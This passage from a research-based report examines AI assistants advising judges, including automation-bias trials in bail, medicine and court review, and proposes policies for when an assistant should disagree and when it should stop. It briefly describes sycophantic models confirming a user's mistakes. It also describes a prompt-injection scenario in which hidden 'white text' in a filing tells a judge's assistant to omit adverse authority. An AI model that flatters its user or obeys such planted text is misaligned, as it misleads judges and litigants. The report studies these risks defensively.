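The judge and the score agreed 70% of the time when the judge had not seen the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this figure as how often judges followed a score they had seen. Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which removed just under a fifth of the disagreements. The judge set a signature bond in 705 cases with the score and 705 without it, so the score had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

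It is harder to measure whether the score improved the decisions. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: setting a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because the person never got the signature bond. The trial's design gets around this. Since chance decided who was in which group, about the same share of people in each would have behaved on a signature bond. If the judge gave fewer of those people a signature bond in one group, the rest must have faced unnecessary cash bail:

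unnecessary bail with the score − unnecessary bail without it = correct signature bonds without the score − correct signature bonds with it.

Both quantities on the right are observable. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, and no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to reject. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for many people who did not need it. The frequent disagreements therefore do not show that the judge was ignoring good advice.

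The final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, show a clearer response. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the county's court commissioners, who run these hearings, moved modestly but significantly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. But across all risk levels, people committed a new crime before their case ended in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

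Griffin and colleagues suspect that outcomes did not change because the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly and because bail itself hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the type of bail. If so, even excellent advice, used well, would barely have changed the crime figures, and we can learn little from the unchanged outcomes about how well the commissioners used the score.

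Machine advice may matter mainly in close cases. The Associated Press (2019) watched a commissioner, Brian Asmus, decide on bail for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". This is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with the modest average effects, since advice that matters mainly in close cases would leave most decisions unchanged.

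Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warn that the trial's design may have influenced its results. They report that only one judge took part in the portion that Imai and colleagues analysed. That judge saw the score in half of the cases, and a person who likes to treat cases consistently might ignore advice that is available only half the time. A judge who saw it in every case might rely on it more. Raji and Liu also model a judge who follows the tool less as its known mistakes accumulate. They explore these effects with mathematics and simulations, so the size of each in a real court is unknown.

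### Overrides and what they reveal

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review two studies of other American risk tools, and in both, judges also often overrode the recommendations. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool recommended, while for Black defendants judges departed towards longer sentences. The tool's influence shrank over the years.

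Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions by 62 judges and found that some of them did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult, details that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address predicted little. A judge can therefore override the algorithm because of real knowledge or a misleading detail, and may feel equally sure either way.

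Lay people are also hard to persuade. In one experiment in the review, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, algorithmic advice made participants more accurate, but they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm, so they would have done better by following more of its advice.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance", though they add that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Their conclusion is a fair reading of the risk-score studies, which mostly find small effects. But how often judges follow advice does not show whether they rely on it too much. To detect over-reliance, a study has to record what judges do when the advice is wrong. Suppose two judges each receive 100 objections from an assistant, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong,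 and each judge accepts 70. The first accepts 55 right ones and 15 wrong ones, and ends up with 20 mistakes. The second accepts 42 right ones and 28 wrong ones, which is 70% of each, so this judge cannot tell good objections from bad and ends up with 46 mistakes.

### From a score to a legal memo

The review excludes legal research and drafting, and there are several reasons to think a judge would treat a memo differently from a score. One is that a score comes without an argument. If people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons, as Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested, a memo that gives reasons should persuade more than a score, whether or not the reasons are sound.

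A judge at a bail hearing has independent information, such as the police account and the lawyers' arguments, that can give grounds to reject a risk score. With legal research, the assistant's memo may be the judge's only source for a case that neither party cited. Rejecting a memo properly also takes longer than rejecting a score, because the judge has to read the cases in it. But the judge can at least check a memo this way, while nobody can look up whether an arrested person is going to commit a crime.

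Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni, in which bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. So when judges depart from risk scores, the reason may be doubt about such tools more than a general habit of deciding alone.

Fluent text could add to the danger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured prose conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. Automation bias can occur without fluent text. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the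 next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion was only a rating, with no argument, yet even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these images right. So the short form of the Dane County score probably doesn't explain why the judge often rejected it. The radiologists had just seen the system get ten answers in a row right, and they were judging ambiguous images with no lawyer to point out a different reading. A judge who has received months of accurate citations from an assistant may be in a similar position when the assistant makes its first serious mistake.

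### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran the largest trial of a language model among working judges, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They enrolled 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts of Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judiciary. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a keyword search over about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. For each request, it retrieved the ten best-matching passages and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open.

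The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups. One received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, with six evening lectures over three weeks and practice in checking citations against their sources. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group took only the general course.

| Group | Judges | Logins, compared with control | Prompts, compared with control |
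|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and specific training | 1,197 | +56 | +212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | +10 | +25 |
| General course only (control) | 182 | – | – |

Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where many judges were trained early with districts where few were. At the median level of exposure, where about 20% of judges had received JudgeGPT and the specific training, courts resolved 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1%, and the drop was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

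The gain in resolved cases is statistically robust but is based on a single year of records after the training. It is also surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the trained fifth of judges, they must have resolved about 30% more cases, even though the average trained judge opened the tool only about 60 times in 40 weeks.

Training changed both how often judges used JudgeGPT and what they used it for. Trained judges used it relatively more to improve and summarise text and less for open legal questions, which the course had warned tended to produce invented answers. Across all users, nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided on the conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated more substantial work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little guidance.

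This shift makes it harder for an assistant to disagree when it should, because a request to polish a draft, unlike an open question, gives it no reason to search both sides of the law. In the late claim, a well-trained judge might write the dismissal personally and ask the assistant only to tidy the language. That reduces the risk that the assistant will invent a case, but the assistant will raise the higher court's decision on hospital stays only if it checks the law without being asked.

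None of the trial's main outcomes measures how judges responded when JudgeGPT was wrong. The researchers did not plant errors in its answers, and the counts of logins, prompts and resolved cases do not show which answers were mistaken or whether the judge noticed. Appeals are a weak substitute, because a litigant may miss the error or be unable to afford a challenge. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it will take several years for there to be enough of them to be useful.

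The researchers also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. GPT selected the later opinion in about 59% of pairs for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, against 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with GPT's choices 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But these comparisons were based on the clarity, facts and legal reasoning in the written opinions, and a clear opinion can still rely on a misread case.

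### Physicians who received flawed advice

The missing experiment has been done in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered, error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

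Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered unadjusted scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained it.

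The whole gap can't be attributed to automation bias, because the trial had no group that worked without AI. The comparison combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that the other physicians got from correct advice. A physician who ignored ChatGPT completely might also have scored below 84.9%. The result does show that training and free choice did not make flawed advice harmless.

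Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect reading of a heart rhythm in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians who worked without the chatbot. However, the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have responded to a serious error by the chatbot.

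*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. Such a light may work less well in law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that, on contested appeals, models agreed with one another far more often than with the courts, so three models could all rate the same mistake highly.

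Like judges, the physicians were qualified professionals who received fluent, reasoned advice on a written case, had limited time, and made the decision themselves. But a judge usually has more than 12 minutes for each case, and two lawyers with a motive to attack errors. A judge can also open a cited decision to see whether it contains the quoted sentence, which is a more definite check than most diagnoses allow.

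These protections don't always work. Lawyers can't challenge a memo they never see, and a judge with a long list of motions may not open the decision. The trial is therefore good evidence that expertise and AI training won't reliably protect a judge from a wrong memo, but its 14-point result can't be used to estimate how often such memos would mislead judges.

### What follows for open disagreement

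The risk of over-reliance doesn't justify the assistant staying silent when it disagrees, because the judge may take silence as approval. An objection at least gives the judge two answers to compare. It may therefore be more dangerous for the assistant to wrongly agree with a judge than to wrongly disagree, although none of these trials separated advice that confirmed a person's first view from advice that contradicted it.

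An assistant that objects openly can still mislead the judge. It cannot count on the judge to catch its errors, so it has to check its reasoning before it objects, and it should give the judge what they need to prove it wrong. If the weak point in version A is whether the holding covers this claimant, the assistant should say so, since a judge short of time will probably check only one thing.

The opposite risk is that the judge ignores a correct objection. To reduce it, the assistant should give evidence the judge does not already have. "I disagree with the planned dismissal" is little better than a risk score, and an experienced judge could reasonably override it. A binding decision that neither party cited gives the judge more reason to reconsider, because the judge's first view did not take it into account. In version B, the assistant may have only a mild preference between two persuasive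 decisions. The judge will probably discount that preference, and the assistant should not try to prevent this by sounding more certain than it is.

False alarms connect the two risks. If judges behave as Raji and Liu suppose, each mistaken objection makes them more likely to ignore later ones, including one that would have prevented an error. If an assistant objects to every debatable ruling, the judge may have stopped paying attention by the time a case like version A arises.

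An objection can improve a ruling even when it fails, so nobody should evaluate the assistant by how often it persuades the judge. Suppose the judge in version A reads the decision and finds that it covered only patients who could not communicate, while this claimant wrote to a lawyer from the ward. The judge then dismisses the claim for a reason that was not in the original plan. The assistant's objection failed, but the ruling now deals with the one decision that could have overturned it.

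## When to raise a disagreement, in what form, and when to stop

Chambers need a policy on which disagreements an assistant should raise, so that it catches mistakes without objecting so often that the judge stops paying attention. The assistant could object whenever its research supports a different conclusion from the judge's, object only to clear legal errors, or set out both sides without giving a view.

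### Three policies for speaking up

One argument for speaking up whenever the research points against the judge's view is that a judge can often dismiss a mistaken objection in a few minutes, whereas correcting a mistaken ruling takes an appeal, which many litigants can't afford. Another is that a low threshold gives a model that tends to agree with its user fewer grounds for staying silent. A third is that the judge, who is accountable for the ruling, then makes it knowing the case against it.

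Judicial independence means that judges decide cases without outside pressure from the government, the parties or other judges. One private objection hardly threatens it, but thousands of judges may use the same model. Suppose the model slightly favors the decision that paused the limit in version B, and tells every judge who faces the question. The pause could become the usual rule across a country even though no higher court had adopted it. Using several vendors might not solve this because, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, different models often give the same answer.

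If the assistant raised only clear legal errors, it would leave discretionary choices to the judge, much as appeals courts do. But the assistant would have to decide which errors are clear, and models are often confident when they are wrong. Applied strictly, the policy would also keep the assistant silent in version B, where the judge may lawfully follow either court but would want to know that the courts disagree.

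In the invented example used earlier, the judge first gets 150 of 1,000 cases wrong. The better assistant raises 205 objections, 85 of them mistaken, and misses 30 errors. Suppose it is instead restricted to clear errors, and so objects to 40% of the judge's wrong views and 1% of the right ones. It then raises about 69 objections, only eight or nine of them mistaken, but misses 90 errors.

Which policy is better depends on how many objections the judge examines. A judge who examined every objection and resolved each one correctly would correct 120 errors under the broad policy and 60 under the narrow one. If false alarms led the judge to examine only a third of the broad policy's 205 objections, the judge would correct about 40 errors. The broad policy does better than the narrow one only if the judge examines more than half of those 205 objections.

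Setting out both sides without giving a view poses the least risk to the judge's independence. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that AI has substantively shaped can have the legitimacy of human law, even if the AI reproduces legal reasoning perfectly. Anyone who doubts that it can has reason to object even to an accurate recommendation. Giving no view also leaves the judge clearly accountable for the decision.

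In version A, however, a balanced memo would mislead the judge, because binding authority is all on one side. Withholding a view also doesn't remove its influence, since a leaning can affect which cases a memo includes and how it describes them. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) worry that an AI clerk could introduce ideological bias covertly, and think the judge can do only so much about it. A judge can discount a stated preference more easily than a hidden one. The balanced-memo policy produces no false alarms, but it takes up the judge's reading time in every case, even when the planned ruling is sound.

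The right policy depends mostly on the kind of disagreement. When binding authority contradicts the planned ruling, the assistant should state plainly that the ruling would be an error. When only persuasive authorities conflict, it should set out both sides and say which it prefers only if the judge asks. On a matter of discretion, it should speak up if the judge has overlooked something that the law requires judges to weigh.

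Disagreements over how a settled rule applies to the facts are harder to classify. The assistant can point to testimony or a comparable case the judge may have missed, and keep its conclusion to itself unless the judge asks. No published experiment appears to have compared these policies among working judges, so the case for this division rests on argument.

### Before or after the judge has a view

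Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether the timing of an AI's advice affects people's judgements. In their first experiment, 150 lay people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

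One group gave their own judgment (high, medium or low probability of guilt), then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it. The other group first saw the rating and responded to it, then gave their own judgment without the rating on the screen.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, case with wrong advice | 66.2% | 36.8% |
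| Own judgment, both cases with correct advice | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Response to the wrong advice while it was on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

With wrong advice, people who judged first were right far more often. With correct advice, the order of the groups reversed. (The percentages in that row count only people who got both cases right, so they are not comparable with the others.)

But judging first did not protect people once they saw the wrong advice. Their share of right answers fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong rating. The published counts imply that another 67 chose "medium", so the bad advice seems to have left many people undecided without fully convincing them.

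The second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine clearer cases and a scale from 0 to 100. It confirmed the harm from wrong advice but not the benefit from correct advice. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating averaged 18 for the probability of guilt, and people who had already seen it averaged 28. With correct advice, the groups did not differ significantly. While the wrong advice was on screen, only about 30% of each group got all three affected cases right.

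Some earlier work gives more support to judging first. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again.

The participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiments were not judges, and the AI gave them a rating without reasons. A judge who can open a cited decision has a better way to catch an error. Even so, thinking about a case first may not make bad advice harmless. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person decide first, the AI offer a second opinion, and a third party resolve any discrepancy. In chambers, a law clerk could read the cited decision before the judge reconsiders, but the judge must make the final decision.

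### Early help and late editing: the Minnesota trial

Early help may do less harm when it explains the law than when it supplies a verdict. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota with about 100 second- and third-year law students. The students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar subject (restrictions that bind later owners of an object) and write a memo explaining the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and were told to check its answer against the sources.

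Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions from memory and spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the rule to a client's problem, all without AI. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. One group therefore used AI from the start, and the other used it only for the final revision.

Students who used AI from the outset wrote better first memos, by 50% to 70% according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. They showed no loss of comprehension, although the researchers had predicted that early use of AI would weaken their grasp of the law. They also wrote better second memos without AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explained that this later advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo.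 He concluded that the students had carried over a better understanding of the rule.

The final revision improved weak memos and made strong ones worse. The students' ranking stayed much the same while their work became more average, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time let the model blur wording they had chosen carefully. Imprecise grading could also explain part of the pattern. A memo that scores unusually high once will tend to score lower the next time, and a low-scoring one higher, even if its quality hasn't changed. The trial had no group that revised without AI, so it can't show how much of the change this explains.

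The trial didn't test disagreement, because nobody planted errors in Gemini's answers and the students had no planned result for it to challenge. But together with Agudo and colleagues' results, it suggests that the assistant can set out the relevant law early, in neutral terms, and should hold back any opinion on the outcome until the judge has a provisional view. If the assistant finds binding authority against the judge's plan, it should report that authority immediately, as a clerk must.

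If the judge asks for help with the wording of a finished draft and the assistant notices a legal problem, it should report the problem separately from its edits. A tired judge could easily miss a legal correction among thirty changes of style.

### A flag with its evidence: default judgments in Los Angeles

The assistant can express a disagreement as a flag, a question, a two-sided memo or an alternative draft. A flag is a short warning that names a specific problem and points to the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that raises flags in cases where nobody else is likely to object.

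A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant does not respond to the claim. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt-collection suits, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to point out mistakes. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted default judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, for example because the creditor had sued too late. It should have awarded less in 10% and required corrections first in 32%. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier version based on 100 cases, reported that 37 needed corrections, four should have received a smaller award and four should have been refused. The estimates for serious defects are based on few cases, but both audits found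 many errors that the court had missed.

The tool, called the Default Assistant, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find quotations and tables in the filings that bear on each requirement. After software confirms that the quoted material appears in the filing, the model marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with links to the evidence.

In a trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, half of them with the tool. Students using the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and about a quarter faster. On one requirement, which covers the date of the last payment and the four-year limit for suing, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. Students working alone were right 41% of the time when they rejected a case on that ground, compared with 57% for students using the tool. The tool therefore reduced false alarms, with no sign that students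 caught fewer real defects.

Students caught most of the tool's mistakes but still followed some of them. They had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, while the court's attorneys have less time and more experience, so the gains in court could be larger or smaller. The trial is too small to show much about the most serious defects. Students with the tool rejected nine of 11 requests with such defects, and students without it rejected eight.

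The design avoids two problems that a judge's assistant has. The tool reports on every requirement, including those it marks as satisfied, so nobody has to guess what its silence means. It also reaches its conclusions without access to the reviewer's opinion, so it can't adjust them to match.

A flag works best when checking an answer takes less time than finding it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues had 206 law students work with legal complaints. When AI highlighted passages, the students finished 30% faster. Worledge and colleagues note that AI-written summaries made the students neither faster nor better. In version A, a flag can name the higher court's decision and quote its holding, which the judge can check quickly. In version B, a flag can only show that a second decision exists, because no quotation can prove which court reasoned better.

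### Questions, two-sided memos and alternative drafts

A question such as "Does the limit run while the claimant is in hospital?" is polite and leaves the reasoning to the judge. Asking is appropriate when the assistant doesn't know the answer, such as whether the claimant in version B was too ill to instruct a lawyer. In version A, the assistant already knows the answer, so a question would make settled law look open.

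A two-sided memo suits version B, where the judge has to choose between two lines of reasoning. Chambers might go further and tell the assistant to argue against every planned ruling. Organisations have long assigned people to oppose the favoured plan as devil's advocates. In a 1990 review of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.

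Sincere disagreement seems to work better than playing devil's advocate. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a group member who held a minority view stimulated the others' thinking more than one who argued as a devil's advocate. One experiment suggested that the devil's advocate prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed.

A language model probably can't hold a view in the way those dissenting group members did. But the judge can still ask whether its objection depends on the case. An assistant told to attack every ruling will object whether the ruling is right or wrong, so its objection isn't evidence of a mistake. Its arguments may still help a judge test a draft, as long as the assistant labels them as an exercise and not as the result of its research.

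An alternative draft is a full opinion that reaches the other result. Writing one can show whether the contrary reasoning is coherent, and a judge who is torn in version B may want to compare two complete opinions. But a full draft takes the longest to check, and a busy judge may be tempted to sign a finished text, so the assistant should write one only on request. In version A, the judge needs a citation and a quoted sentence, which would be harder to find in a ten-page opinion.

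### Who receives the warning: deviation alerts in Chinese courts

The Los Angeles tool gives its findings to the person reviewing the case. Systems in some Chinese courts also involve the judge's superiors. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" function, which local courts were developing to detect judgments that differ significantly from those in similar cases.

There are good reasons to want such warnings. China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) links the technology to a policy of China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, that judges should apply the same standards as in earlier cases. Two people who did the same thing should not receive different sentences because they came before different judges. An unexplained departure from those standards may also signal carelessness or bribery.

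*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and court documents to describe how warnings from these systems become pressure to conform. When a draft diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the system alerts the judge, who must justify the divergence to the court's leaders before continuing. Court authorities often decide which cases count as similar. Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning, and that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it.

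In Yibin, China, the smart court system can send warnings to higher-ranked courts, where a person assesses the case, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*. Chinese judges are accountable for life for the quality of their judgments, so a judge who overrides a warning that a superior can see takes a personal risk.

Liu Guixiang, a judge of China's Supreme People's Court, said that humans must make the final decisions (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). But formal responsibility doesn't remove the pressure to conform, and may add to it, because a judge who will be blamed for an unusual ruling has a reason to avoid one.

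Luo gives no figures on how often judges change a draft after an alert, so the size of the effect is unknown. China's courts are also under more political control than many others. Still, a court elsewhere could create some of the same pressure by letting its chief judge see how often each colleague overrides the assistant.

A deviation alert can also push a judge towards the wrong result. In version A, courts have dismissed many claims filed after the one-year limit. A system that only compared outcomes might accept the judge's planned dismissal and flag the correct ruling as abnormal. An unusual result is a reason for the judge to look again, but it is an error only if it conflicts with the law.

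The assistant's objection should therefore go only to the judge and the chambers staff working on the case. The judge should be able to reject it without explaining why to the assistant or to a superior. The judge remains accountable, because he or she must still give the parties reasons for the ruling, and an appeals court can review them. Administrators need some record of objections to learn how reliable the assistant is, but they can collect one without judges' names.

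### After the judge decides

Once the judge has considered an objection and decided, the assistant should stop arguing, as a clerk does, because the judge is responsible for the decision. Repetition by either the assistant or the judge adds no evidence about the law, but a language model doesn't tire, so it could repeat its objection with every request until the judge gave in or stopped reading.

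The assistant may raise the point again only if it has something new, such as a later decision, an amended statute, an overlooked page of the record, or a mistake in its own earlier answer. Rewording the old argument does not count as something new. The assistant should report its own mistakes immediately, because the judge may have relied on them. If the judge gives a new reason for the ruling, the assistant may respond to that reason once. If it is unclear whether the judge saw the objection, the assistant can ask in one line before it starts drafting.

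The assistant should then draft as instructed, writing the best honest opinion it can for the judge's result. If it deliberately wrote a weak draft, it would be continuing the argument in secret. Refusing to write would give it a kind of veto over the judge's decision.

Whatever the result, the assistant must not misstate the law in the draft. It can write that the court disagrees with a persuasive decision or reads a binding one narrowly. It can't write that a decision held something it did not hold, or that no contrary authority exists when it has found some.

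A judge might ask the assistant to leave a binding decision out of an opinion. An opinion doesn't have to cite every case, but one that rules that a claim was filed too late, without mentioning a binding decision to the contrary, misleads the parties about the law. The assistant should explain this once and leave a marked gap where the opinion needs a reason why the decision doesn't apply. It should not invent that reason. The judge can then decide whether to write one or delete the marker.

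### The end of version A

The judge in version A has now read the higher court's decision and gives a reason for rejecting it. The patient in that case was in hospital because of the accident he sued over, while this claimant was there for an unrelated illness. The judge asks for a draft that grants the motion to dismiss.

Because the reason is new, the assistant checks it. The record confirms that the illness was unrelated. The higher court mentioned the cause of the patient's stay when describing the facts, but its reasoning relied only on how hard it is to bring a claim from a hospital bed. The assistant reports this in a few sentences and adds that the distinction looks weak. The judge considers the point and confirms the instruction.

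The assistant writes the dismissal. The paragraph on the hospital stay reads:

> The higher court has held that the one-year limit pauses while a claimant is in hospital. The claimant in that case was in hospital for the injury he sued over. This claimant's stay had a different cause, and this court concludes that the pause does not extend to it.

The assistant could have made the dismissal look safer by writing that the time limit pauses "only" when the injury caused the stay, but that would have attributed to the higher court a restriction it never set.

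If the assistant found a later decision in which the same higher court paused the limit during an unrelated illness, it would tell the judge before the ruling went out. It finds no such decision, so it doesn't raise the point again, and the judge signs the ruling.

The ruling may well be wrong, but the opinion now accurately describes the higher court's decision, which the claimant's lawyer had missed, and gives the judge's reason for not applying it. The lawyer can challenge that reason on appeal.

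## What court rules allow and what the parties must be told

In version A, the claimant lost because of a distinction that neither side had argued, concerning a decision that neither side had cited. His lawyer learned of both from the ruling. The judge may not have broken any rule about AI, since the assistant's research was accurate and the judge read the decision. But much older court rules cover the parties' chance to comment on the point that decides a case, and here they had none.

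### Court guidance on judges' use of AI

Courts have written their AI guidance mainly to guard against invented cases and other errors. They tell judges to verify what a tool produces. None of the rules in this table covers what a judge should do when the tool's research is sound but conflicts with the judge's view.

| Jurisdiction | Form of the rules | Main instruction to judges | Nearest thing to a rule on disagreement |
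|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Guidance (October 2025) and position statement (October 2026) | Check accuracy and read the underlying documents | None |
| US federal courts | Unpublished interim guidance (July 2025) | Verify all output and do not delegate decisions | Extreme caution on novel legal questions |
| New York State | Court system policy | Stay responsible for AI-assisted work | None reported |
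| European Union | AI Act, with these duties applying from December 2027 | Oversee the system | The person in charge must be able to override it |
| Pakistan | Supreme Court judgment (April 2025) | Always verify output | A warning about automation bias |

#### England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis. It calls AI tools "a poor way of conducting research to find new information you cannot verify". It accepts that the tools may remind judges of material they would recognise as correct, or provide "non-definitive confirmation".

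This advice does not rule out the research in version A, because the judge could verify the higher court's decision by reading it, even though it was new to them. The advice also approves of using AI for confirmation, which is more doubtful. Judges who ask for confirmation usually reveal their view, and a model that tends to agree with its user may then confirm a mistake.

The guidance also lists signs that a party may have used AI to write a filing, including unfamiliar cases and arguments that conflict with the judge's general understanding of the law. Both are sensible warnings about invented cases, but a real decision that the judge has overlooked would look the same. A judge who applied the list to an assistant's memo should treat these signs as a reason to look up the case, not to ignore it. The guidance also warns about "white text", hidden instructions that only a computer can read.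 A party could use it to tell the judge's assistant not to mention a decision that hurts the party's case.

In October 2026 the judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not replace it. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026), the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. An AI assistant that tells a judge it disagrees does none of these things if the judge is free to reject its objection.

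Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. That suits a summary or a draft, which the judge either adopts or doesn't, but it doesn't cover an objection that the judge considers and rejects. Judges may use only approved tools, and only with web access disabled. If that setting cuts an assistant off from online case law, the assistant can find contrary authority only in a built-in database or in the documents it receives, and its failure to find any will be weak evidence that none exists.

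The government is meanwhile testing AI for legal research, which the guidance advises against. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants that would research precedents and summarise documents for Crown Court judges (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, 2026). A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess new uses before they go ahead, so it could set rules for how the assistants handle contrary authority.

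#### The United States

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the federal courts' interim guidance of 31 July 2025 in a letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions judges and staff against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and recommends that they independently verify everything it produces. They should use "extreme caution" if AI helps with novel legal questions, and consider whether to disclose its use and to whom. The advice on novel questions fits the evidence that models' opinions are worth less on contested points of law. It would apply more to version B, where no binding authority exists, than to version A.

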